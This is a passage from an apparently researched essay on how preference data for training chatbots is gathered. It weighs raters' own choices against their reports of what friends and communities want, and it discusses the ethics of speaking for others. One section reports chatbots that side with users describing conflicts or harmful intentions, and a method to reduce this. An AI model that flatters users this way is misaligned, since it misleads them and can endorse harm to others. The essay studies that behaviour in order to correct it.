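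The question does not define "people" either. The researchers limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America, and 89% of the 137 workers identified as White. On 400 rules that 50 workers each rated, women and people from more urban areas tended to give slightly higher estimates of agreement. They were presumably all estimating agreement among the same public, so the differences probably came from their own views or the people they knew.

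The instructions may have made this worse. Workers had to record the judgment a rule expressed even if they disagreed with it, and could then show their disagreement when asked how many people agree. A low estimate could therefore mean that the worker thought few people shared the belief, or that the worker personally rejected it. People building a preference dataset can avoid this confusion by asking raters separately for their own choice.

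Reusing these answers as soft labels creates another problem. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan et al., 2023) did this for the 400 rules that had 50 labels each and another 8,007 that had five each. Its soft labels record the share of workers who chose each option. If all 50 workers judge a rule to be controversial, the soft label puts 100% on one option and looks like perfect agreement, even though the workers think the public is evenly split. If half choose "almost no one" and half choose "a common belief", the label looks divided, but the workers disagree about how common the belief is, not about whether it is right. To train a model on the public's estimated preferences, a developer would have to convert each worker's answer into a share of the public and average the shares.

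Lowmanstone and colleagues also used statistical models to predict how each worker would have labelled the rules they never saw. Filling the gaps this way lowered the average rate of disagreement with the majority by 6 percentage points in the set of 8,007. A developer who did the same with reports about communities could make the raters look more certain than they were.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gives language models the question from *Social Chemistry 101*, with the same five ranges. Neither the models' answers nor the workers' come from a survey of the public, so a match between them would show only that their guesses were similar.

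Datasets of stereotypes rely on a similar distinction between reporting a belief and holding it. An annotator may know that many people in a country consider a neighbouring nation lazy without sharing that view, so a question about the annotator's own beliefs would miss the stereotype. For some of these datasets, annotators therefore report whether a society holds the belief. Their labels suit a developer who wants a model to recognise stereotypes, but a model trained on the same labels as preference data would learn to favour the most widespread prejudices.

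### What workers can estimate about a crowd

The experiment in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing these questions on training data. It tested whether a few workers could predict how a larger crowd would label an ambiguous image. It used 40 photographs of faces with hard-to-read expressions and a five-point scale from negative to positive emotion. As a benchmark, the researchers collected 50 ordinary labels for each face.

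Another 1,960 workers then labelled the faces in one of eight ways. In four of these, workers gave their own view, and in the other four they imagined how 100 crowdworkers would answer. Within each set of four, workers chose one label, ticked every plausible label, ranked the plausible labels, or divided 100 tokens among them. The researchers measured how far each method's resulting distribution was from the benchmark.

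Ticking every label that others would choose worked best. The table shows how many such answers it took to beat ten ordinary labels:

| Method | Answers needed | Reduction in workers | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick every label you think possible | 8 | 20% | 3.2% |
| Tick every label others would choose | 6 | 40% | 21.4% |

The time savings are smaller because ticking the labels others would choose took more time per answer than choosing a single label (about 31% more, calculated from these figures).

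Much of the benefit came from letting workers choose several labels rather than from asking them about other people. The researchers compared the methods using the same total working time for each, equivalent to four ordinary labels. Choosing several labels beat choosing one, but asking workers about others did not differ significantly from asking them about themselves. Asking for the one label that most others would choose was no better than asking for the worker's own.

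Dividing tokens was less successful, which matters because this is the method that produces the shares a soft label needs. Workers put too many tokens on a few labels, however ambiguous the face was. Even with ten or more answers combined, this method was less accurate than ticking labels. People guessing about public opinion make the opposite error, pulling their estimates towards the middle, so a developer could not apply the same correction to both. Chung and colleagues suggest that people notice one interpretation of a face first and then give it too much weight, though their data could not confirm this.

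The most successful method, which asks raters to tick every answer that other people would choose, would be almost useless for a choice between two answers. Most raters would tick both, so the estimate would be 50% for nearly every pair. The method could work if raters used a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or if they compared four answers at once.

AI preferences may also be harder to estimate than labels for faces. The workers predicted the answers of other workers, who were probably much like them, and people disagreed mainly because the faces were ambiguous. Chung and colleagues warn that the approach might not work where personal bias causes the disagreement, as it may when people judge a political speech. Raters guessed poorly about who would find comments on abortion offensive, which supports this warning.

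### Inferring a group's norms from individual ratings

Researchers can also learn about a group's shared norms from its members' first-person ratings, without asking anyone to describe the group. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings from 544 Americans in four groups: Republicans and Democrats who did or did not regularly take part in religious activities. Participants rated five kinds of response to each of a set of prompts from PRISM, from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). The AI could refuse, give brief facts, give detailed facts, explore several perspectives, or offer its own opinion.

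The researchers calculated two measures from the ratings, stability and contrast. Stability is high when members of a group rate the same response alike. If two religious Republicans both give an opinionated answer on assisted dying a 1, the variance of their ratings is 0 and the preference looks like a shared norm. If they give it a 1 and a 5, the variance is 4 and the preference doesn't look shared. Contrast is high when a person rates the responses very differently. Someone who rates the five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a variance of 2, while someone who rates them all 4 has a variance of 0 and seems not to mind how the AI answers.

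For each new question, SPICA looks for similar earlier prompts on which the group's ratings show a clear norm. It gives the model these examples before the model answers, so the model doesn't need retraining. With GPT-4o, the mismatch between the group's ratings of the examples and its ratings for the new question was 1.42, compared with 1.60 when examples were chosen by similarity alone.

People rated the final answers about the same with either method. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.07 points higher than its ordinary ones with SPICA and 0.02 points higher with the similarity method, and the difference was not statistically significant across all the groups. Neither method meaningfully improved the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. The gains with GPT-4o were concentrated among Republicans, who rated its answers 0.16 points higher with SPICA than with the similarity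 method. The result for non-religious Republicans was just statistically significant (p = 0.044), but would not be after correcting for testing four groups. The final comparison probably included no more than about 20 people per group.

The small number of ratings may have limited the method. The design guaranteed only two per group for each prompt, and two people can easily agree by chance. More raters would fix this without asking anyone to guess what others think. However, the method cannot correct for an unrepresentative panel or for ratings that people adjust to look good.

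### When the answers are too similar

Chen and colleagues wrote new responses to PRISM's prompts because the original ones, which came from existing chatbots, did not cover what every group might want. Zhang and colleagues measured how serious this problem is while developing their Community Alignment dataset. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples chosen to match each country on traits such as age, gender and education. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three were picked by hand, one balanced and two with opposing values, such as a religious and a secular answer.

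People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one.

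If every candidate answer is secular, asking about friends cannot reveal this difference. Suppose a devout rater and a secular rater both report, accurately, that half their friends would prefer the first of two secular answers. The soft label is then 50% and the best-fitting d is 0. These are accurate estimates of a preference that hardly matters to anyone, and they would be the same if both groups of friends wanted the same thing.

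The researchers' remedy was to prompt one model to write four diverse answers together. This also raised the share of sets that included an answer emphasising economic and physical security from 30% to 53%. Models trained on answers that a single model wrote this way learned people's differing values better than models trained on separate answers from 21 models.

More varied answers should also make questions about friends easier. A rater may not know which of two similar condolence messages a friend would prefer, but may know very well whether the friend would welcome a reference to God. Studies comparing first-person and social-circle questions should therefore use answers that differ in ways people would notice. Otherwise, researchers may wrongly conclude that raters know nothing about their friends.

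Community Alignment could supply such answers, but it has too few ratings per prompt to serve as a benchmark for individual prompts. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 sets of answers, and a percentage estimated from ten people has a standard error of up to 16 points. The written explanations that accompany 44% of the ratings may be more useful for learning what divides people.

### Labels from simulated stakeholders

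Another approach replaces the rater's own preference with the views of the people an answer would affect. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* to make chatbots less likely to side with users who describe a conflict with someone else. Their method, PlurPO, uses a language model in every role instead of human raters.

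The model reads the user's message and identifies three other people with a stake in the situation. For example, if a researcher asks whether to have an AI write their conference reviews, the stakeholders might include someone who submitted a paper. The model then writes ten possible answers and judges whether each stakeholder, and the user, would accept or veto each one. An answer that everyone accepts counts as better than an answer that anyone vetoes, and the researchers train the model on the resulting pairs.

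To check whether the stakeholders mattered, the researchers trained another version in which the model simply chose the answer it preferred. They tested both versions on 1,000 requests for advice and 1,000 statements in which users described harmful intentions. An AI judge classified the answers. Of the answers that explicitly endorsed or criticised the user's action, the endorsement rate is the share that endorsed it. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

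| Source of training labels | Advice: endorsement rate | Advice: endorsed / criticised | Harmful intentions: endorsement rate | Harmful intentions: endorsed / criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.83 | 95 / 20 | 0.52 | 80 / 73 |
| Model's own preference | 0.89 | 152 / 19 | 0.59 | 119 / 82 |
| Simulated stakeholders | 0.49 | 137 / 145 | 0.03 | 24 / 831 |
| Human answers, for comparison | 0.50 | 190 / 193 | – | – |

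Changing whose view the model considered had a large effect. On requests for advice, the model trained with stakeholders endorsed users almost as often as the one trained on its own preferences (137 times compared with 152). Its endorsement rate was lower mainly because it criticised them far more often. On harmful intentions, however, endorsements themselves became rare.

The close match with the human rate on advice does not show that training alone produces a realistic rate of endorsement, because the researchers chose the settings partly to reach the human rate, using a separate set of advice questions. Endorsement also kept falling with each round of training, from 0.83 after the first to 0.45 after the third, before a final step that corrected another fault. The comparison between the two trained versions is more informative, although settings tuned for one may not have suited the other.

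PlurPO used simulated stakeholders rather than people, so it provides no evidence that human raters can report their communities' preferences. It also combines views with a veto rule, so one objection is enough to reject an answer that three out of four parties accept, whereas a soft label would record 75% support. The veto can reject every answer, which leaves nothing to learn from. This happened when the researchers first tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, and they had to adjust the prompts and settings.

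Human raters could do part of this job by judging whether the friend or partner in a user's story would find an answer acceptable. A developer could then check their judgments with people who have been in the friend's or partner's position in similar conflicts. These judgments are about what the people affected by an answer would accept, which may be quite different from what the user's wider community wants.

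### A direct test on AI answers

PRISM, Community Alignment and SPICA record people's own preferences, while *Social Chemistry 101* and the experiment on faces include estimates of what others think. None combines raters' own choices between AI answers with reports of how their social circles would choose. A study that did both would not need to be very large.

It could use 60 pairs of answers in one country. Some pairs should concern subjects that people discuss with friends, such as assisted dying, religion and raising children. Others should differ only in style or length, because raters may know much less about their friends' tastes in those. The answers in each pair should differ clearly, and the researchers should write new ones so that no participant or AI model has seen the results before. Each participant would judge 20 pairs:

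| Participants | Number | Question | Answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the country's adults | 1,200 | Own choice | 400 |
| Crowdworkers, group 1 | 300 | Own choice | 100 |
| Crowdworkers, group 2 | 300 | Social circle | 100 |
| Crowdworkers, group 3 | 300 | Both, in random order | 100 |

The random sample, which provides the benchmark, should be a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, because people who sign up for online panels may be unusual in the same ways as the crowdworkers. With 400 answers per pair, the benchmark share would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, before allowing for weighting. The first two groups of crowdworkers show how each question performs alone. The third group shows whether answering one question changes the answer to the other, and provides the data for the homophily correction.

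When a question has two possible answers, the natural measure of error is the gap between the estimated share and the benchmark. A five-point scale requires a distance between whole distributions. Chung and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers in the wrong place by how far they would have to move. If an estimate wrongly puts 10% of people at "A slightly better" instead of "A much better", one step away, the distance is 0.1. If it puts them at "B much better", four steps away, the distance is 0.4. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both mistakes the same score.

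The researchers should also count how often each question identifies the more popular answer, because the question with the smaller error can still get the winner wrong. In the example with three raters, the estimate of support for A was 67% from the raters' own preferences and 45% from their circle reports. If the benchmark were 53%, the circle estimate would be closer, but it would wrongly make B the winner.

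A fair comparison would use the strongest version of the first-person method. The researchers should weight the crowdworkers' own choices by age, education, religion and politics, since a developer could do this without asking about friends. They should also compare the questions at equal total working time, because the advantage of asking about others in the experiment on faces disappeared under that condition. Their uncertainty estimates should account for the same raters judging many pairs, so that one unusual group of raters is not counted as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

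The final step would be to train a separate reward model on each kind of label and test how well each model predicts the random sample's choices on pairs left out of training. Errors in individual labels might cancel out across many pairs, but a reward model would learn any mistakes that raters share.

### The benchmark is also a first-person report

This test is partly circular because it measures reports about other people by how closely they match what people say about themselves. The experiment on faces had the same problem because its benchmark was 50 workers' own labels, which asking enough similar workers for their own labels was bound to reproduce eventually. Election studies avoid this problem because their benchmark is a secret ballot.

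The test can still show whether social-circle questions correct for an unrepresentative panel, because the random sample is representative. It cannot show whether they correct for dishonesty, because people in the random sample may be dishonest too. Suppose 60% of people in both groups privately enjoy a flattering answer, but only 40% admit it. A social-circle question that correctly produced 60% would appear to be wrong by 20 points. Truth-serum payments would not show which figure is right either, since they reward answers by comparing them with other people's statements.

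To reduce the problem, the researchers could report results separately for pairs that nobody has a reason to lie about, such as two explanations of a tax form, where people's own choices are a reasonable standard. For sensitive pairs, they could use the benchmark sample to run the anonymity test suggested earlier. If support for the flattering answer rose in the more anonymous half and moved closer to the circle reports, that would suggest the reports reflected something people were hiding.

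The developer could also observe behaviour. For example, participants could ask a question, receive two answers, and continue the conversation with either one without rating them. Choosing an answer gives people less reason to manage an impression than rating does, though what they choose to read is not always what they would endorse on reflection. If choices, ratings and circle reports were consistent, the developer could be more confident in each.

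The researchers could also test raters' knowledge of their friends without knowing what the whole country thinks. They could ask some raters to invite a few friends, have each rater predict the friends' choices, and let the friends choose for themselves. This would directly measure how well people know what their friends want from an AI. The friends' answers would still be first-person reports, and friends who accept an invitation may be unusually close to the rater, so the test would probably overstate how well raters know their wider circles. If raters predicted even these friends' choices no better than they would by assuming their friends agree with them, a developer would have little reason to collect circle reports on a larger scale.

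## Whether a report about others can replace their own say

If raters could describe their communities perfectly, a developer could learn what share of a country's adults prefer a given answer on assisted dying by asking only a few hundred of them. That would be enough for a forecast, but people who want a say in how a chatbot behaves may not accept a correct guess about their views as a substitute for being asked.

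### Three jobs a rater can do

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can play: extension, evidence and authority.

Some raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle. InstructGPT's developers chose contractors partly for agreeing with them, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If such a rater disagrees with a designer, the designer can overrule the rater.

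Raters who provide evidence give designers a reason to believe something, such as that a claim about a medicine is false or that a community finds a joke offensive. A designer who ignores good evidence is likely to be wrong about the medicine or the community.

Raters who exercise authority give designers a reason to act, even if no independently correct answer exists. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A parliament, for example, can decide whether shops may open on Sundays without first finding a correct answer. Coyne argues that raters could have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to it.

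The wording of a question suggests which role a rater should take. Most of these examples are Coyne's:

| Wording | Role it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Which best fits company policy?" | Extension |
| "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Evidence about a community |
| Is this statement true, given what you know? | Evidence about a fact |
| As a representative of the community, how would you weigh helpfulness against harmfulness? | Authority |

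Raters asked to judge whether an answer is offensive could take any of the three roles. One may apply the company's rules, another may consider what the neighbours would find offensive, and a third may give a personal verdict. The developer would then be averaging answers to different questions. However, better wording cannot by itself give raters the authority to speak for others. Three hundred crowdworkers who signed up for paid work do not become a country's representatives by being told that they represent it.

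### Counting people's views without giving them a vote

Coyne treats a representative sample as the default source of evidence about a community, but accepts that some people may be unusually good at detecting its views. A developer who only wants an estimate could use either the sample or these people's reports if they are equally accurate.

A report about people cannot replace their own say if the aim is to give them authority. Panelists who report on their friends may draw on the views of many more people, but those friends don't make any decisions. They did not choose the panelist, probably do not know about the question, and cannot correct the report or change their minds after reading the two answers. Members of parliament also vote on behalf of people they have never consulted, but voters can remove them.

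In most preference datasets, the friends lose little when someone else reports their views. Crowdworkers are rarely a random sample, and developers seldom promise to follow their decisions, so first-person ratings usually carry no authority either. The loss matters more when a company wants the public to decide something.

Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. He recommends relying on evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and mainly on the designers' judgment for style. Asking people about their communities therefore suits a developer who wants to know whether a community would find a particular answer offensive, but it is a poor way to decide whether a chatbot should argue for assisted dying at all. A representative panel could still read reports about communities before voting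 on that question, as legislators read opinion polls.

Coyne also warns developers against claiming one model while using another. If a company trained a chatbot on crowdworkers' guesses and then announced that the public had chosen the chatbot's values, it would be shifting responsibility onto people who had no control over the result.

### What people like and what they think is proper

A report can also accurately describe a community's norms rather than its members' own preferences. A rater who says that "people here wouldn't want a chatbot to say that" might mean that the neighbours would dislike the answer, or that they would disapprove of anyone who gave it, even though they might enjoy reading it in private.

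The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms helps separate these meanings. As *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises it, an empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. Bicchieri distinguishes both from a personal normative belief, a person's own view of what people ought to do.

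Fashions depend only on empirical expectations, because people follow them when they expect others to. Social norms such as queuing also depend on normative expectations. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, adds that anticipated approval or disapproval helps sustain such norms.

A developer could ask a rater about each of these separately:

| What the question measures | Question about answer B |
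|---|---|
| Preference | Do you prefer B to A? |
| Personal normative belief | Do you think a chatbot should give B? |
| Empirical expectation | How many of the people you know would choose B? |
| Normative expectation | How many of the people you know think a chatbot should give B? |

The social-circle question asks raters what they believe people in their circle do (an empirical expectation). A rater who has only heard friends talk about right and wrong may instead report what those friends think people should do (a normative expectation). Asking for both would at least show raters that the questions differ. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) points out that an empirical expectation is still a belief, so researchers cannot treat it as a record of what people do.

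### Paying people to identify a norm

Economists can measure norms without asking people for their own opinions. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, recruited 199 people at three American universities to read about someone dividing $10 with a stranger. Participants rated each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the researchers picked one action from one situation at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to participants whose rating of that action matched the most common rating in their session.

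Participants therefore had to think about how others would judge the action, and the obvious guide was whatever norm they all recognised. In one version of the game, the person dividing the money started with all $10 and could give some away. In another, both people started with $5 and one could take from the other.

| Final division | How it came about | Most common rating | Share giving that rating |
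|---|---|---|---|
| $8 and $2 | Giving $2 | Somewhat inappropriate | 51% |
| $8 and $2 | Taking $3 | Very inappropriate | 55% |
| $5 and $5 | Giving $5 | Very appropriate | 83% |
| $5 and $5 | Taking nothing | Very appropriate | 89% |

Participants judged taking more harshly than giving even when the final amounts were the same, so the norm applied to the action as well as the outcome. The ratings also helped predict how other participants divided real money. The researchers estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate.

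This procedure could measure norms for chatbots too. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used it to study what people consider appropriate when a language model plays such games on someone's behalf. A developer could ask members of a community how appropriate it is for a chatbot to give answer B, and pay them for matching one another's ratings.

A person can know several groups' norms and follow only one, so the developer would have to say whose ratings to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked people born inside and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality, and had them try to match the ratings of either a random participant from their university or someone from a specified group.

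The rater's own role in the situation may matter less. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) used the procedure with people dividing the money, people receiving it and uninvolved observers, and all three groups identified similar norms. This is encouraging for using informants, but the norms of a simple game may be much more widely known than those of a religious community, which outsiders can easily misjudge.

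The method can also find a strong norm that few people support, because unlike the Bayesian truth serum, it pays raters for siding with the majority. Suppose 70% of adults in a devout town privately accept answer B, but nearly everyone believes the neighbours disapprove of it. Raters who want the bonus will call B inappropriate, and most of them will win it. The result would correctly identify the norm people expect others to apply, but not how many people privately accept B.

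*Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how pressure to conform and mistaken impressions of what others do can produce unpopular norms, which it attributes to the same mechanism as pluralistic ignorance. The model still needs testing against data on real people, but a developer can look for the pattern in survey answers. If 30% of a community say that a chatbot should not give answer B, yet members believe on average that 75% of their neighbours would say so, the norm may have less support than it seems. The gap could also arise because some people hide their disapproval of answer B from the researcher.

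### When a chatbot should follow the norm

A chatbot often has good reason to follow a norm that its user dislikes. Someone writing a condolence letter to a devout family needs to know what the family will consider proper. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats norms as shared solutions to coordination problems, so people who depart from them may be worse off. Norms also protect other people from the user. Someone with $10 to divide with another person may want to keep all of it, and a chatbot that considered only this preference would help them do so.

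The case for following a person's own preferences is stronger when the conversation is private and affects nobody else. If a resident of the devout town asks what assisted dying involves, they gain nothing from a chatbot that shares the town's reluctance to discuss it. If the chatbot avoids the subject with everyone, it may also strengthen the false impression that nearly everyone disapproves.

Norms change as well. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues built, each person has an AI assistant that holds an estimate of the person's values. At every step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate and the person's current values. If those values change once and then stay the same, the share of the gap that remains after n steps is

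(1 − λ)^n

If the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the person's current values at each step (λ = 0.1), 35% of the gap remains after ten steps. In the full model, the assistant also pulls the person back towards its outdated estimate, and the researchers warn that strong, unchanging alignment can lock in old values. These results come from simulations of personal assistants, not observations of a community, but a developer who surveys a town's norms only once has in effect set λ to zero, because the estimate never updates.

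A reasonable default would be to give norms more weight when an answer affects other people or the user has to act among them, and preferences more weight in private. A chatbot can often respect both by answering the question and mentioning that many people locally would disapprove. This does not resolve the case of people who sincerely want a chatbot to refuse to discuss assisted dying with anybody. Surveys can count them, but how far their wishes should limit other users is a political question, which Coyne would leave to people with the authority to decide it.

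### The objection to speaking for others

Some critics would object to informants even if their reports were accurate. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One example is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote stories in the first person as an Indigenous woman. In 1988, a group of Indigenous writers asked her to make room for them, and she agreed. They objected to the effect of her work on writers who could tell such stories themselves, but did not question her intentions.

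Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects both what they say and how much authority others give it. Describing other people always involves interpretation, and privileged speakers have often made things worse for the people they meant to help. Restricting people to speaking for their own group does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide how narrow the group should be, and it is not obvious, for example, that a white woman can speak for all women.

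Alcoff considers speaking about others hard to separate from speaking for them, so a developer may struggle to defend the method by replying that raters only speak about their friends. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, explains how speaking about a group can turn into speaking for it. When an audience relies on someone's account of what a group wants, that person becomes the group's informal representative, even if neither the person nor the group agreed. By this standard, a rater who estimates what religious conservatives would choose may become their representative without knowing it.

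Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, describe how charities had to consult local communities during preparations for a forest-conservation programme in Uganda. The charities divided people into groups such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then invited "representatives" whom those groups had not authorised. Townsend and Lupin accept that finding typical members can be a sensible way to gather data, but the charities were wrong to count the representatives' attendance as consultation with the community. Developers who ask people about their communities can make the same mistake if they treat good evidence of what a group wants as the group's consent.

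Informants may also understate disagreement within a community, even if they report shares rather than a single verdict for the group. Suppose 20% of religious conservatives would prefer answer B. If half of them keep quiet among fellow believers, and informants assume that quiet members agree with the majority, the estimate will be 10%. A confidential survey of 50 randomly chosen members would include, on average, ten who prefer B, and they could say so themselves.

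### People who never take surveys

The best argument for using reports about others is that a dataset built only from volunteers' own preferences leaves out many people, including some who have no internet access, no time or no trust in researchers. Their friends and relatives may well be in the panel. In the American election research, respondents' contacts were closer to census figures on age and education than the respondents themselves were.

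Alcoff also recognises that people with influence who refuse to speak for anyone may be abandoning a responsibility. Few critics would want to stop the activist Rigoberta Menchú from speaking for Indigenous Guatemalans. Salkin suggests that outsiders may have good reason to represent a group when its members cannot access a forum or would risk serious harm by speaking up. For example, a member of a strict religious community who supports assisted dying might be safer being counted anonymously among a respondent's friends than being a named member of a panel.

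This reply justifies using informants as evidence when the alternative is having no information about the missing people. It does not give those people a vote, and it fails for isolated communities that no rater knows. Developers usually have another option too, since they can recruit people by post or in person.

Salkin argues that those who represent marginalised groups should consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. A developer could apply this by showing its estimates to some members of the group and asking what is wrong or missing. It could also keep disagreements in the labels and state publicly that the estimates came from other people's reports.

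### People represented by AI agents

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested how people feel when an AI speaks for them. They recruited participants through Prolific, with quotas to match the US population, and analysed results from 746 of them. Each participant took part in three processes, in random order, for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy on its own.

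Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper's headline figure, from a questionnaire after each process, is that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. The published effects imply about 58% when participants compared all three at the end, and only 40% for ratings during the discussions. On fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference from direct participation was not statistically significant.

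Inaccurate representation does not seem to explain why people preferred to take part themselves. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and their judgments of its accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. Some said they had lost agency, and one wanted "more human involvement and not just in the very beginning". Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more when they joined the discussion than when an agent joined for them (15.4 versus 13.9 percentage points), so people who let others speak for them may miss a chance to reconsider.

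The study shows that people can accept a representative and still prefer to speak for themselves. The study is much weaker evidence about neighbours as representatives. Every participant agreed to take part and gave an interview first, even in the single-AI process, while the friends whom respondents describe in a social-circle survey do neither. No participant was represented by another human, and the direct discussion included no other humans. The participants had volunteered through a survey platform, so the results reveal little about people who never volunteer.

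Researchers could test the closer comparison by having raters invite their friends to a study. Some friends would choose between the AI answers themselves. In a second group, the rater would ask each friend about the subject and then report the friend's choice. In a third, the rater would report the choice without asking. The researchers could then show each friend the recorded choice and ask whether they accept it as their contribution. If friends object to accurate reports only when nobody asked them, developers could have raters talk to their friends first. If friends object even when they were asked, developers should use the reports only as evidence and let people decide for themselves.
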